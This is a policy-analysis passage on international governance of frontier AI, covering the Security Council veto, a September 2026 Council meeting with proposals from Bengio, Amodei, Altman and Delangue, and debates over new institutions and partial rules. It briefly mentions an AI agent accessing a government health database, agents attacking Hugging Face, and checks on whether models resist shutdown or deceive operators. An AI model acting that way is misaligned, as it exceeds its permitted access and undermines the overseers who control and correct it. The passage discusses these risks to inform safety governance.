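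Defenders of the resolution can answer that the Council passed it unanimously after consulting other states in an open debate. They can also point to its statement that nothing in it alters the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of their agencies. These points are reasonable for weapons that nearly every government wanted to keep from terrorists. They would be less convincing for AI, because many countries want the technology and would suspect the permanent members of keeping it for themselves.

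The veto limits the Security Council more than doubts about its legitimacy do. The United States and China could each block a resolution that restrained their own developers, and could later block any penalty for breaking one. A permanent member can also shut down compliance monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so the panel stopped work even though the sanctions remained in force.

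The veto would help in one respect, because it makes a Council resolution with no end date hard to repeal. If a permanent member regrets its vote, any of the other four can veto a repeal, and the member cannot withdraw as it could from most treaties. The permanent members know this, so they would be careful about what they accepted.

### The Council's meeting on frontier AI

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all members at the time, issued a joint statement on AI and international security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). The meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems and the possible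 loss of human control.

France's legal argument for involving the Council was that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter of international peace and security. The argument gained support that day when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

The four invited speakers all wanted more international cooperation, but they asked for different things. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals:

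- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added verification of commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.
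- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and rapid reporting of incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe and under control.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked in July, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. He also wanted more open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not control the technology.

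Licensing comes closest to the halt in the sample obligation, because a developer without a licence would have to wait. Amodei's list covers the obligation's testing, reporting and verification. His ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be the easiest part for the Council to adopt, since Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw biological weapons in private hands. For the same reason, the ban would add little, and it would not address loss of control. Delangue's preference for open source is hard to combine with an emergency halt, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

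Some of these speakers run companies that the rules would bind. Their support removes one obstacle, but they may prefer rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a complaint from Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, that technology companies call for governments to act together but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions of AI.

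The permanent members disagreed more than the speakers did. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global structure. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

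A binding UN Security Council resolution would need the United States and Russia to change their positions, and China to accept specific limits as well as general principles. For now the Council's fast procedure is of little use against frontier AI, though a severe incident could change that within weeks, as the attacks of September 2001 did for terrorism. Governments that want to be ready could draft the text in advance. It would need to include a capability threshold that a technical body can revise, a temporary halt, and a named group of evaluators, since the Council has none of its own.

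### Would a new institution weaken treaties that work?

Critics of a separate institution argue that it would take money, staff and political attention from existing treaties, some of which already reduce the danger of mass-casualty weapons. If a new AI agency left the chemical weapons inspectors short of money, the world might be less safe overall.

Resources are tight. UNODA describes funding for work on Resolution 1540 as increasingly constrained and competitive, and the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has only about four people. By contrast, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker. A small foreign ministry with only one disarmament expert could not send that person to an AI meeting and a biological weapons meeting on the same day.

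But embedding would use the same resources, and perhaps more of them. If states told the chemical weapons organisation to test AI models without giving it more money, it would have to pay computer scientists from the budget for chemical inspections. A separate agency would at least have its own budget, which members could compare with what they give to the older bodies. It would also hire different people, because few people can both inspect a chemical plant and evaluate a language model.

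Institutions with related tasks can also help each other. In March 2026, the chemical weapons organisation and Uganda's government and tax authority ran a course for African states on illicit chemical transfers. A UN official there explained how Resolution 1540 complements the chemical weapons treaty. The treaty provides for inspections, and the resolution requires states to pass laws against private traffickers. An AI agency could similarly test models and pass any evidence of weapons work to the existing inspectors.

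The objection is strongest against a new institution with a vague and very wide mandate. In their journal article *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp apply their comparison to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence and see potential in a well-designed central regime that covers "a set of coherent issues". Testing frontier models for catastrophic dangers fits that description. An agency that also dealt with copyright, jobs and digital development would compete with many more organisations for the same money and delegates.

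Political attention is harder to protect than a budget. Presidents and foreign ministers can push only a few negotiations at once, and a government that disliked an older treaty could use the new one as an excuse to neglect it. States could partly guard against this by copying Resolution 1540's clause on existing treaties, which leaves the powers of the older agencies intact, but no clause can make ministers attend meetings.

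### Would partial rules give false assurance?

The opposite objection applies to embedding. If states add a weapons test to one treaty and a reporting duty to another, governments and the public may think the problem is under control. They might then relax other precautions or stop working on stronger rules.

Resolution 1540 looks almost completely successful because 185 of 193 states have submitted reports, but a report may describe laws that a government only plans to pass. A future AI body could likewise announce that 185 states had reported on their testing of frontier models, although most of them have no such models to test. Readers would learn almost nothing from that total about the few reports that matter, those from states with frontier models.

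A certificate for a single model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose evaluators under a biological weapons treaty correctly found that a model gave a novice no useful help with pathogens. If the developer then advertised the model as internationally approved, customers might assume that someone had also checked whether it resisted shutdown or deceived its operators.

Even so, false assurance is a reason to reject partial rules only if it adds more risk than the rules remove. In the ten-year model, shallow rules leave a risk of 42% even if deep rules never arrive, compared with 48% if states do nothing until they adopt deep rules in the sixth year. Partial rules are therefore better than a long wait. But if states could have agreed on deep rules in the third year, and shallow rules made governments complacent enough to delay them until the sixth, the risk would rise from 31% to 32%.

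Nobody knows which of these situations the world is in. American and Russian statements to the Council suggest that deep rules are more than three years away, which favours taking partial measures now. But a serious accident could shorten the wait, and governments could then use a weak scheme to claim they had already acted.

Drafters can reduce the danger without giving up the partial rules. They can require every certificate to list which dangers evaluators tested for and which they did not. They can measure compliance by the share of frontier developers covered, so that a report from a country with no such developers does not raise the total. They can set a date in a shallow agreement by which members must decide on a mandatory halt, and publicly name any government that refuses to discuss it.
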